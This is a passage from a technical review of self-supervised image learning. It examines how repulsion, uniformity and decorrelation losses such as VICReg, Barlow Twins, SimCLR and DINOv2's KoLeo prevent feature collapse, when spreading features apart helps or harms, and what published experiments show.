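Bardes and colleagues explain that the variance term has to use the standard deviation, not the variance, because the gradient of the variance vanishes near collapse. If a coordinate has standard deviation s, the derivative of its variance with respect to s is 2s, which is only 0.02 at s = 0.01. VICReg instead uses √(s² + 0.0001), where the small constant prevents division by zero. The derivative of this expression at s = 0.01 is 0.71, so the push away from collapse is about 35 times as strong.

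Whitening imposes the same conditions exactly instead of penalizing violations. For each batch, a whitening layer subtracts the average, rotates the vectors onto the axes of their covariance matrix, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates back. The coordinates then have equal variance and no correlation. The covariance matrix must have full rank, which is impossible when the batch has fewer images than the vectors have coordinates, so Hua and colleagues whiten the coordinates in groups. Shuffling the coordinates among the groups at every step reduced the remaining correlations and improved k-NN accuracy.

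Small changes to such a layer can undo its effect. Hua and colleagues tested this with a simpler layer that only rescales each coordinate to variance one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.9% to 34.5% when they added 0.1 to the variance before dividing, because coordinates with very little variance then stayed small. It fell to chance (10%) when the layer could learn its own output scale, which lets the network shrink the coordinates again.

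### Decorrelation as hidden repulsion

Penalizing correlations between coordinates turns out to be almost the same as penalizing similarities between images. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, arrange a batch as a matrix K with one column for each of N images and one row for each of M coordinates. Let L_images be the sum of the squared dot products between different columns, and L_coordinates the sum of those between different rows. Then

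L_coordinates + Σ ‖row‖⁴ = L_images + Σ ‖column‖⁴

The two sides are equal because KKᵀ and KᵀK have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and so the same sum of squared entries. For three images at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), if we count each pair in both orders, L_images is 2 and the columns contribute 3, for a total of 5. The rows are (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.8), so L_coordinates is 0.46 and the rows contribute 4.54, which also adds up to 5.

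If all the columns have one fixed length and all the rows have another, the two losses differ only by a constant, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount. Garrido and colleagues state this for the special case where rows and columns have length one, which requires N = M. More generally, if each embedding has length one, each row must have length √(N/M).

Most methods fix the lengths in only one direction, so the two losses can differ greatly. If every image is at (1, 0, …, 0), L_images is as large as it can be for unit vectors, but L_coordinates is zero because only one coordinate is ever nonzero. Decorrelation alone therefore allows complete collapse. Barlow Twins and VICReg prevent it by also requiring every coordinate to vary. Garrido and colleagues found that in practice the term from the unfixed lengths stayed within a factor of ten of its lowest possible value, far from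 its value under complete collapse.

Although Barlow Twins and VICReg never compare two images directly, their penalties have nearly the same effect as a repulsion loss. L_images is, up to a constant factor, the mean squared cosine that the Contraction Mapping Model uses as its repulsion loss. It differs from the contrastive loss, which also depends on other powers of the cosine. The theorem does not cover BYOL and SimSiam, which Garrido and colleagues connect to it only informally, through analyses of linear networks.

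Garrido and colleagues also tested the equivalence by turning VICReg into a contrastive method step by step, training each version on ImageNet for 100 epochs. VICReg reached 68.1% accuracy. Replacing its sum of squares with a sum of exponentials, as in the contrastive loss, gave 68.0%. Applying that loss to images instead of coordinates gave 67.9%.

SimCLR initially scored lower, at 66.3%, but reached 68.6% with VICReg's projector and better settings. Part of the earlier gap came from a mistake in popular SimCLR code that made the gradients too small when training used several processors. After 1,000 epochs, a version of SimCLR that standardizes each coordinate reached 72.6%, and VICReg reached 73.3%. The higher published scores of methods without explicit repulsion are therefore weak evidence that repulsion is a disadvantage.

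### Centroid Spectral Coupling

A recent method combines alignment and decorrelation in a single term. Sepanj, Ghojogh and colleagues (2026), in *Centroid Spectral Coupling*, scale the embeddings of an image's two copies to length one and average them. The average, or centroid, has length one if the copies agree and is shorter if they don't. The loss depends on the eigenvalues λⱼ of the centroids' second-moment matrix:

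L = 1 − ((1 + κ)/r) Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ/r)

Here r is the batch size or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller, and κ sets the balance between alignment and spread. The loss is zero only if all copies agree and the r eigenvalues are equal. If the centroids use only k directions, the loss is at least

(r − k)/(r + κk)

For complete collapse, k = 1 and the bound is (r − 1)/(r + κ). With r = 128 and κ = 10, that is 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the minimum penalty for losing half of the directions is only 0.08, so this loss, like the uniformity loss, is much better at preventing complete collapse than at preventing milder dimensional collapse. With κ = 1, the minimum penalty for losing half of the directions would be 0.33.

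Sepanj and colleagues also prove that complete collapse is a saddle point, where tiny changes that spread the vectors out lower the loss. They acknowledge that this holds for vectors that can move freely and doesn't guarantee that a network will escape collapse.

They compared the method with VICReg, Barlow Twins and MMCR. MMCR also averages the copies, but it maximizes the sum of the singular values. The table gives linear-probe accuracy with a ResNet-50. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

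| Dataset | Centroid Spectral Coupling | MMCR | VICReg | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.69% | 82.13% | 81.97% | 83.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.92% | 54.50% | 45.32% | 54.77% |
| Imagenette | 80.97% | 78.90% | 79.95% | 78.27% |

Each result comes from a single run on a small dataset, and the comparison includes no contrastive method. In shorter runs on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds, the lead over MMCR was only 0.7 points.

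Two further experiments show why the loss needs both alignment and spread. Raising κ from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-100 increased the cosine between copies from 0.71 to 0.87 but cut the effective rank from 77 to 24, and accuracy was highest at κ = 10. When Sepanj and colleagues rescaled the centroids to length one on CIFAR-10, the effective rank rose from 48 to about 150, but the cosine between copies fell almost to zero because rescaling removes the only part of the loss that rewards agreement.

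Centroid Spectral Coupling has no explicit repulsion term, but for a given level of alignment, its loss is lowest when the mean squared dot product between centroids is lowest. Like the squared cosine, it therefore has the weakness that equal clusters on the coordinate axes can reach a loss of zero.

### When explicit repulsion adds something

A squared-cosine repulsion term is largely redundant if the loss already keeps every coordinate's variance high and the correlations between coordinates low. The choice between the two forms then depends mostly on compute and memory. VICReg's usual settings of 8,192 coordinates and 2,048 images give a covariance matrix with 67 million entries, while a table of similarities between the images would have 4 million. The covariance matrix would be smaller if there were fewer coordinates than images.

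Repulsion can help more with a method like SimSiam, which has no term that keeps the features spread out and can lose dimensions in a small network. It can also complement VICReg if it depends on more than the covariance matrix, as the Gaussian and KoLeo losses do. For example, the four equal clusters that get a perfect W₂ score would also satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance terms if scaled up. Both a Gaussian loss and LeJEPA's comparison with a full Gaussian distribution would favour splitting these clusters, but this helps only if the images within a cluster differ in ways that matter for a later task.

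## When does spreading features apart do harm?

Repulsion does harm when it separates images that a later task treats as alike, or when it preserves variation that the task does not need. It can also fail to help, because a repulsion loss depends on where the vectors lie but not on which image each one represents.

### Evenly spread features that are useless

Suppose a network maps 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, to 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, and all copies of a photograph share its point. Alignment is perfect, and uniformity is as good as 1,000 points allow. If the cats fill one half of the circle and the dogs the other, a linear probe can classify every photograph correctly.

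Rearranging the photographs so that cats and dogs alternate leaves the losses unchanged. A linear probe can only cut the circle into two arcs, and the numbers of cats and dogs in each arc differ by at most one, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50.1%. A k-NN test with k = 1 would do even worse, since every cat's nearest neighbours are dogs.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos is a Ladder*, prove more generally that when K classes are scattered in this way, accuracy is about 1/K even though the contrastive loss is at its minimum. The argument holds only when there are many more images than dimensions, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels when there are few images.

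Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, make this requirement precise for two equal classes. If no two images can produce the same altered copy, then for any encoder there is another with an equal or lower contrastive loss and a linear-probe error of at least

½ − O(√(d log N / N))

where N is the number of images and d is the number of dimensions. With 1.28 million images and 128 dimensions, the square root is about 0.04, so (up to a constant factor) the second encoder is barely better than guessing.

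### When copies of different images overlap

The counterexample fails if different images of the same class can produce identical copies. For example, random cropping might reduce photographs of two cars to the same picture of a wheel. The network has to give that picture a single vector, so perfect alignment requires both cars to have that vector too. If two cats at different points on the alternating circle shared a copy, the copy could not lie at both points, so alignment would no longer be perfect.

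Wang and colleagues use a graph that links two images if they can produce the same augmented copy. If links connect all the images in each class, directly or through other images, and none join different classes, perfect alignment puts each class at a single point. Repulsion can then spread the classes apart without splitting them.

The augmentation has to be strong enough to link images within a class but not so strong that it links different classes. In a simulation with classes clustered on a sphere, Wang and colleagues made each augmented copy by moving a point up to a distance r. The learned features mixed the classes at r = 0, separated them at r = 0.1 and mixed them again at r = 1.5. Moderate cropping also gave the best accuracy on real images.

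A proposed check that needs no labels measures the share of augmented copies of images whose nearest neighbour comes from a different image. Across SimCLR and BYOL on three datasets, accuracy tended to be higher when this share started high and fell a lot during training.

### Can overlap explain why contrastive learning works?

Saunshi and colleagues found that altered copies of different images overlap very little in practice. They trained a network to identify which of the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies. If copies of different images almost never coincide, the graph has few links, yet contrastive learning still works well on CIFAR-10.

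Their explanation is inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training procedure to find some solutions rather than others. In their example, each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label depends only on the first few coordinates, and the augmentation multiplies the others by a random number between 0 and 1. The signs don't change, so a flexible encoder can still tell the inputs apart and place each one anywhere.

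| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Scattered labels | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Trained two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear network has the highest loss but the best accuracy of the three trained encoders. It is too simple to scatter the inputs arbitrarily.

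The same thing can happen with images. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that augmented views of different images could not overlap. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, both flexible designs, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not use the pixels and still did well. With SimCLR's usual augmentations and no added pixels, all three networks behaved similarly, so scattered labels seem to be a risk mainly when augmentation is weak or leaves an easy shortcut.

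Later theory shows that what contrastive learning recovers also depends on the network. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity recovers only the groupings that suit its architecture. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when the data does not meet a diversity condition, no amount of it lets the contrastive loss recover the data's underlying structure unless the network is suitably constrained.

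Overlap and inductive bias are compatible explanations. A network that responds to shapes may give similar vectors to crops of two different wheels, even if the crops differ in every pixel. Calder and Lee's proof combines the two explanations by assuming that augmentation connects the images in a cluster and that the network limits how much features vary across the cluster relative to how much they vary between augmented copies of one image.

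*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) assumes that copies of an image lie within a small distance ε of each other, rather than aligning perfectly. Under this assumption, the guarantee is weaker for classes whose images are linked only through long chains, because small differences can add up along the chain. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) considers full connection and perfect alignment unrealistic for data from several domains, but still expects better-connected classes to vary less internally.

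### Pushing apart images of the same class

Even when the network groups images sensibly, repulsion works against part of that grouping, because some negatives, called false negatives, belong to the same class as the original image. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that with C classes of equal size, about 1/C of the batch shares an image's class. In a batch of 256, that is about 25 images if there are 10 classes, but an average of 0.26 if there are 1,000.

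Wang and Liu call the resulting conflict the uniformity-tolerance dilemma, where tolerance is the average cosine similarity between images of the same class. A low temperature makes the features more uniform but less tolerant, because it concentrates the push on near neighbours, which often belong to the same class. If a photograph of a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a photograph of another cat and 0.2 with one of a truck, the other cat gets 1.8 times as much of the push as the truck at a temperature of 1, but about 5,300 times as much at 0.07.

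They trained networks at different temperatures on four datasets and ran linear probes. The table shows some of the results, with uniformity given as the negative of the uniformity loss. The lower rows use a version of the contrastive loss that repels only the 4,095 nearest negatives.

| Loss | Temperature | Uniformity, CIFAR-10 | Tolerance, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
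|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negatives | 0.07 | 3.86 | 0.04 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| All negatives | 0.3 | 3.60 | 0.18 | 83.3% | 75.1% |
| All negatives | 1.0 | 2.96 | 0.37 | 82.2% | 63.6% |
| Nearest negatives | 0.07 | 3.88 | 0.03 | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Nearest negatives | 0.7 | 3.87 | 0.03 | 84.2% | 74.7% |

With the ordinary loss, accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on all four datasets, which is consistent with a compromise between spreading features apart and tolerance. Wang and Liu point out that high tolerance is not a goal in itself, since tolerance is highest when the features collapse completely.

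The dilemma doesn't easily explain the last row, however. Its features are as uniform as those in the first row and no more tolerant, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.4 points higher. Many of the 4,095 nearest negatives must also be false negatives, since each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. High uniformity and low tolerance therefore can't fully explain the poor results at 0.07. The problem may be that almost all of the repulsion acts on a few images. Wang and Liu suggest that these images can look so much like copies of the original that pushing them away interferes with alignment.

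### How much do false negatives cost?

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that false negatives hardly change the loss when there are many classes. They compare a common variant of the contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to leave out false negatives. For C classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

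log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

for any encoder. This is 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.07 for 100.

The bound assumes a temperature of 1. At temperature τ, e² becomes e^(2/τ), which raises the bound for 100 classes to about 2.2 at τ = 0.3. False negatives can therefore matter much more at the temperatures that work best.

A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in accuracy. Luthra and colleagues trained networks with both losses and ran linear probes using 100 labelled images per class. Leaving out false negatives raised accuracy from 86.3% to 95.6% on CIFAR-10, from 61.7% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 81.3% on mini-ImageNet. Training used labels only to remove false negatives, so these gains roughly indicate what a perfect correction could achieve.

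The ordinary loss still does fairly well, and Luthra and colleagues have a convincing explanation. How easily two classes can be separated depends mostly on how much each class spreads along the line between their centres. Measured relative to the distance between the centres, this spread fell about tenfold during ordinary contrastive training, while the total spread within classes fell only modestly. The features of images in one class can therefore move apart in other directions without making the classes much harder to separate.

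### Correcting for false negatives

Without labels, a method has to estimate which negatives are false. According to *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026), existing methods compare each negative with several views of the original image, measure how similar texts are, or group images into clusters and treat each cluster as a class.

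Recent work on chest X-rays, where many patients have the same disease, shows two ways to use guesses about which negatives are false. *SCCL-DT* (2026) removes suspected false negatives from the loss without treating them as positive pairs. *SentZero* (2026) leaves them in but adds a pull between a sentence from one patient's report and the best-matching parts of another patient's X-ray. Removal seems safer when the guesses are unreliable, because a wrong pull brings different diseases together, while a wrong removal loses only one push among many.

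Other methods adjust the temperature. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) replaces the fixed temperature with an adaptive one, and *MM-TS* (2026) uses temperature and margin schedules on data with a few common classes and many rare ones.

### Uneven class sizes

Spreading losses can favour the wrong features when classes differ in size. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) connects SimCLR, VICReg and two other methods to K-means, a clustering algorithm that works best when clusters are about the same size. Suppose a dataset has photographs of 900 dogs and 100 cats, and half of the photographs were taken indoors. Separating dogs from cats gives unequal groups, while separating indoor from outdoor scenes gives equal ones, so the loss may be lower for the indoor/outdoor feature, which doesn't help identify the animal.

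Assran and colleagues trained several methods on ImageNet with only a few classes in each batch. They used eight classes per batch for SimCLR, and two for VICReg and for MSN, which groups images into clusters. Every image still appeared equally often over the whole run. Compared with batches drawn from 960 classes, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 points for both VICReg and MSN. It fell by less than one point for MAE and data2vec, which have no term that spreads features over the batch.

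Results on depth estimation hardly changed, so the networks seem to have learned simpler visual features instead of failing altogether. But the test is severe and does not isolate the effect of class size, because half of the negatives are false when a batch contains only two classes.

Assran and colleagues propose replacing the target of equal-sized clusters with a power law, which allows a few large clusters and many small ones. This improved transfer after training on iNaturalist 2018, a set of species photographs whose classes naturally differ in size.

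The harm may also depend on the form of the repulsion. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes and found that the spectral contrastive loss, which repels through squared dot products, was more robust than SimCLR's loss, especially without a projector. In their linear theory, SimCLR's features mostly follow the variance of the data, which depends on class sizes. Features learned with the spectral loss instead follow the variance of the augmentation, which is independent of class sizes.

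### Neural collapse

Supervised training causes a different kind of collapse, which can be useful. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied classifiers trained past the point where they make no errors on the training data. They found that the features of each class shrink towards a single point while the class centres spread out into a regular simplex, a pattern they named neural collapse.

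The arrangement is ideal for telling the training classes apart. Luthra and colleagues prove that it also minimizes their version of the contrastive loss that excludes false negatives, if the classes are equal in size and there are enough dimensions. But the arrangement erases differences within a class, such as those between dog breeds. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data was associated with worse results on new images or new tasks.

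Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both the harm and the benefit of spreading features apart. They trained an image network, VGG17, on 100 ImageNet classes, applying KoLeo to the backbone features to limit collapse and adding a projector with fixed weights to encourage collapse. They tested the backbone and projector features on eight other datasets.

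| Features | Error on new classification tasks | Unfamiliar images accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone (less collapsed) | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Projector (more collapsed) | 66.4% | 65.1% |

Spreading features apart makes it harder to notice an image that belongs to none of the classes, because looser clusters leave less empty space between classes. But spread-out features also keep more of the detail that new tasks need.

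Removing the KoLeo repulsion loss raised the backbone's error on new tasks from 41.9% to 44.6%, which supports using repulsion to improve transfer. Replacing group normalization with batch normalization, another way of rescaling features inside the network, had a larger effect, raising the error by 10.1 points. Harun and colleagues also warn that too much repulsion may hurt accuracy on the original classes.

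### When losing a direction helps

Dimensional collapse can help if the lost direction is irrelevant to the later task. Ziyin and colleagues studied this in a linear network by giving the repulsion part of the contrastive loss a weight β. If the data has variance a along a direction and the augmentation adds variance c, the direction collapses when

(1 − β)c > a

At the usual β = 1, no direction collapses. At β = 0.5, a direction collapses if the augmentation varies more than twice as much as the data. For example, if a = 1 and c = 3, the left side is 1.5 and the direction collapses. Raising β to 0.8 reduces the left side to 0.6, which prevents the collapse.

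Ziyin and colleagues tested how dimensional collapse affects a later task, using inputs (x₁, x₂) where the task was to predict a multiple of x₁. When strong augmentation noise affected only x₂, the network dropped x₂ and the prediction error fell. When the noise affected both coordinates equally, the collapse removed x₁ as well and the error rose. They conclude that dimensional collapse is neutral in itself.

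Losing the same information can help one task and hurt another. Ignoring colour might make it easier to recognize car models but harder to recognize flowers. Stronger repulsion would preserve information about colour in both cases, so it is the safer choice when the later tasks are unknown.

### When to expect stronger repulsion to help

"Stronger repulsion" can mean a larger weight on the repulsion loss or a lower temperature. A larger weight should help when features have lost directions that later tasks need, as when a supervised network must distinguish finer classes than those it was trained on. It should do little harm when there are many classes of similar size, because false negatives are then rare.

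Spreading features apart is more likely to do harm when a batch contains only a few classes or very uneven ones, or when the augmentation is meant to remove variation that the later task should ignore. It can also do harm by weakening alignment, a trade-off that Wang and Isola measured directly. Wide spacing alone does not ensure good transfer. Hypersolid, for example, had weaker results on other datasets.

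Lowering the temperature adds a further risk because it concentrates the repulsion on near-duplicates and members of the same class. On every dataset in Wang and Liu's experiments, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 improved results, but lowering it further to 0.07 made them worse.

Neither change is likely to help if the network can tell images apart by an irrelevant detail, such as the added pixels. More repulsion would only increase the reward for using that detail. The remedy is an augmentation that removes the detail or a network that tends to ignore it.

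## Do repulsion losses improve results on image tasks?

Repulsion losses usually improve results on image tasks, but the gain depends on what else in the training keeps the features spread out. If nothing else does, a repulsion loss can raise accuracy from chance to a useful level. In a method that already spreads its features, it tends to add a few tenths of a percentage point.

Training many networks with one family of losses shows whether spread and accuracy are correlated. Comparing trained networks from different methods gives weaker evidence, because the methods differ in many other ways. Measuring the effect of a repulsion loss requires adding or removing it while keeping everything else the same.

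### Hundreds of encoders

Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, 64 on indoor scenes from NYU-Depth, 45 on ImageNet-100 and 108 on sentences from books. They varied the weights of the contrastive, alignment and uniformity losses, sometimes setting some to zero, as well as settings such as the temperature, batch size and number of embedding dimensions.

The most accurate image encoders had low values of both the alignment loss and the uniformity loss. When Wang and Isola changed only the relative weights of these two losses on STL-10, accuracy was highest at intermediate weights and fell towards either extreme. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across all the encoders, since a bad learning rate could worsen both the losses and the accuracy without one causing the other.

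They also compared the best encoder trained with only the contrastive loss to the best one trained with only the alignment and uniformity losses.

| Test | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity losses |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, linear probe | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100, linear probe | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| NYU-Depth, error using a late layer | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
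| NYU-Depth, error using the layer before it | 0.7575 | 0.7592 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The two losses did better than the contrastive loss on all three classification datasets, but only the gain on ImageNet-100 is more than one percentage point. The ImageNet-100 result comes from a single run, while the contrastive result is an average of 67.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On depth estimation, which loss does better depends on the layer used for the test. The two losses also have more settings to tune than the contrastive loss, which may have given them more chances to produce a good encoder.

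Fang and colleagues later trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and got a similar result, 65.08% for the alignment and uniformity losses and 63.43% for SimCLR.

On sentences, the two losses did clearly worse than the contrastive loss, by 3.75 points on film reviews and 2.91 on product reviews. The positive pairs were neighbouring sentences, which can have quite different meanings. This may have hurt the results because the alignment loss keeps pulling a pair together until the vectors are identical, while the contrastive loss pulls only weakly once the two are much more similar to each other than to the negatives.

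### What the fine-tuning test shows about cause

Wang and Isola's fine-tuning test gives better evidence about cause. They took an STL-10 encoder trained with the contrastive loss at a temperature of 2.5, far above the best value they found (0.19). They then trained it further with the alignment loss, the uniformity loss or both. Using only one loss improved the property it targets, alignment or uniformity, but worsened the other and lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily when they used both.

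All these runs started from the same encoder, so differences in architecture or earlier training cannot explain the results. Changing the losses changed accuracy, but greater uniformity was not enough by itself to improve it. No run changed uniformity while holding alignment fixed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of uniformity.

The encoder also had a lot of room for improvement because it was trained at a temperature of 2.5, where the repulsion in the contrastive loss does little more than lower the average cosine similarity. An encoder trained at a good temperature might gain much less from the same fine-tuning.

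### Adding a loss to an existing method

Fang and colleagues added two uniformity losses, their own Wasserstein distance (W₂) and Wang and Isola's Gaussian loss, to four existing methods. They used a ResNet-18 and evaluated it with linear probes. Of the four methods, MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that stores past embeddings to use as negatives, and Zero-CL removes correlations between coordinates and between images. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results, with changes in percentage points.

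| Method | W₂ before | Accuracy before | Change with Gaussian loss | Change with Wasserstein loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 1.07 | 60.27% | +0.94 | +3.41 |
| BYOL | 1.20 | 63.66% | −0.98 | +1.50 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.23 | 68.19% | +0.22 | +0.28 |
| Zero-CL | 0.15 | 68.50% | −0.06 | +0.05 |

A low W₂ means that the embeddings are already well spread. The Wasserstein loss helped MoCo v2 and BYOL, which had a high W₂, although BYOL had the highest W₂ and gained less than half as much as MoCo v2. Barlow Twins and Zero-CL had a low W₂, and their results changed so little that the differences could be noise.

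The Gaussian loss helped MoCo v2 less, probably because it lowered W₂ by only 8%, compared with 74% for the Wasserstein loss. This is consistent with the fact that the Gaussian loss falls very little with each extra dimension.

BYOL's drop of 0.98 points is hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues list no predictor for that run. If they removed the predictor, the Gaussian loss was replacing the part of BYOL that normally prevents collapse, and a drop of about one point would be a fairly good result.

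These results also roughly indicate how much of the difference in accuracy between methods comes from spread. With the Wasserstein loss, MoCo v2's embeddings were almost as evenly spread as Barlow Twins', but the loss closed only 3.4 points of a 7.9-point accuracy gap. For BYOL, it closed 1.5 of 4.5 points. Alignment got worse in both cases, which may have cancelled part of the benefit. For MoCo v2, the average squared distance between copies rose from 0.46 to 0.66.

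*T-REGS* (Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues, 2025) tested another repulsion loss in the same way and extended the test to ImageNet. The loss finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the vectors in a batch, and pushes linked vectors apart. Like KoLeo, it acts mostly on near neighbours, but it also pushes clusters apart because some links have to join them.

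| Dataset | BYOL | BYOL with T-REGS | Barlow Twins | Barlow Twins with T-REGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 65.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.3% | 80.8% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

All eight changes are positive, and BYOL gained more than Barlow Twins on every dataset except ImageNet-100. The gains on full ImageNet are small, at 0.7 points for BYOL and 0.1 for Barlow Twins. Mordacq and colleagues took most of the baseline numbers from earlier papers, so part of each gain may come from differences in training code.

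### When nothing else prevents collapse

The gains are much larger when the rest of the method does not prevent collapse. In 50-epoch ImageNet runs, Mordacq and colleagues found that a network trained only to pull copies of an image together collapsed, while one that also used T-REGS reached 66.1% accuracy. The result depended heavily on the loss weights. Other settings gave 45.4%, 25.7% or complete collapse, a far wider range than the differences between most published methods. The outcome of a comparison between two repulsion losses can therefore easily depend on which one was tuned more carefully.

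*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* reports linear-probe accuracy averaged over five random seeds. Accuracy was 38.7% without negatives or a penalty against collapse, 49.2% with a penalty, and 51.6% with a contrastive loss instead. The penalty gave a higher effective rank than the contrastive loss, but lower accuracy.

Spreading the features does not always make them useful. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trains an image network and a text network to predict each other's embeddings. Training only to pull matching images and captions together reduced the effective rank to 3 and left ImageNet accuracy close to chance. SIGReg, the penalty that compares embeddings with a Gaussian cloud, raised the effective rank, but the image features still did not transfer to other tasks. Predictors with stop-gradient improved the match between images and text, but linear-probe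 results remained weak. Combining predictors, stop-gradient and SIGReg worked best.

Whether repulsion helps can also depend on the task. *VL-JEPA* (2025), which predicts the embedding of a text answer from an image or video, compared the contrastive loss with three losses that only pull the prediction towards the right answer. The contrastive loss was generally better, but a cosine loss did better at answering questions about images. *VL-JEPA* also found that the text encoder should learn at only 5–10% of the normal rate. This makes the targets change slowly, which may be why the pull-only losses were competitive at all.

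### KoLeo in large image models

The best-known use of a repulsion loss in a large image model is KoLeo, the nearest-neighbour loss, in DINOv2. DINOv2 trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The student has to match the teacher's output for the whole image, working from a different crop, and the teacher's output for patches that are masked in the student's input. KoLeo acts only on the vectors for whole images.

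*DINOv2* (2023) reports what happened when its authors removed KoLeo from their best model and trained both versions for the same number of steps.

| Test | Without KoLeo | With KoLeo |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-M, image retrieval | 55.6 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet-A, linear probe | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| ADE20K, labelling every pixel | 47.2 | 47.1 |

Adding the KoLeo loss improved retrieval by 8.3 points but ordinary ImageNet classification by only 0.5. The gain on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, was between the two. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, adding KoLeo raised k-NN accuracy by 2.3 points and linear-probe accuracy by 0.6.

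This makes sense given how the tests use the features. Retrieval and k-NN rank images by distance, so crowded vectors cause mistakes. A linear probe can compensate for crowding by putting large weights on small differences. ADE20K depends on the features of individual patches, which KoLeo does not push apart.

KoLeo may also help retrieval because it can spread the same vectors that a later search would compare. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), which adapts this kind of training to radar images, applies KoLeo to the backbone features before the projector. Most repulsion losses act on an embedding that the user discards.

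Mordacq and colleagues also found large retrieval gains on MS-COCO when they used T-REGS to fine-tune CLIP, a network that embeds images and captions in a shared space. The share of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct rose from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 41.6% with T-REGS. The share of captions for which the top-ranked image was correct rose from 36.9% to 41.5%. The gains on Flickr30k were smaller, at 2.0 and 0.1 points. Extra repulsion helped here even though CLIP's own loss is contrastive and so already includes some.

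Changing the training data had an even larger effect on DINOv2. Replacing 142 million random web images with a curated set of the same size raised its retrieval score on Oxford-M from 54.3 to 64.6.

*DINOv3* (2025) keeps KoLeo in a model with 6.7 billion parameters. It gives the loss a weight of 0.1 and computes nearest neighbours within groups of 16 images. Groups this small, drawn mostly from a collection of 1.7 billion images, will rarely contain near-duplicates, so KoLeo here mainly pushes apart the representations of unrelated images.

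KoLeo did not prevent a different problem in DINOv3. During long training runs, the patch features became more similar to the vector for the whole image, and accuracy at labelling pixels fell. Another loss fixed this by keeping the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

Spreading vectors apart can also bring almost no benefit when it is applied to the wrong ones. DINO-style networks describe each image by its similarity to a set of learned vectors called prototypes, many of which can become duplicates. *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (2024) applied KoLeo to 8,192 prototypes. This raised the number of distinct prototypes from 1,045 to 8,192, but k-NN accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 72.39% to 72.62%.

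*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026) introduces JEM, which trains a student to match a teacher patch by patch and does not use KoLeo. To prevent collapse, JEM rewards predictions that are confident for each image but varied across the batch. Another loss term preserves the pattern of similarities between patches. In models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters, JEM consistently beat the DINOv2 method at segmentation and was competitive at classification. At the largest size, using a twelfth of the training data, it also beat DINOv3 at panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects.

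This comparison of JEM and DINOv2 shows that a large image model can perform very well without directly pushing image vectors apart, though JEM still needs a way to keep its outputs varied. The comparison does not measure the effect of removing KoLeo, because the two models differ in many ways.

### Hypersolid's mixed results

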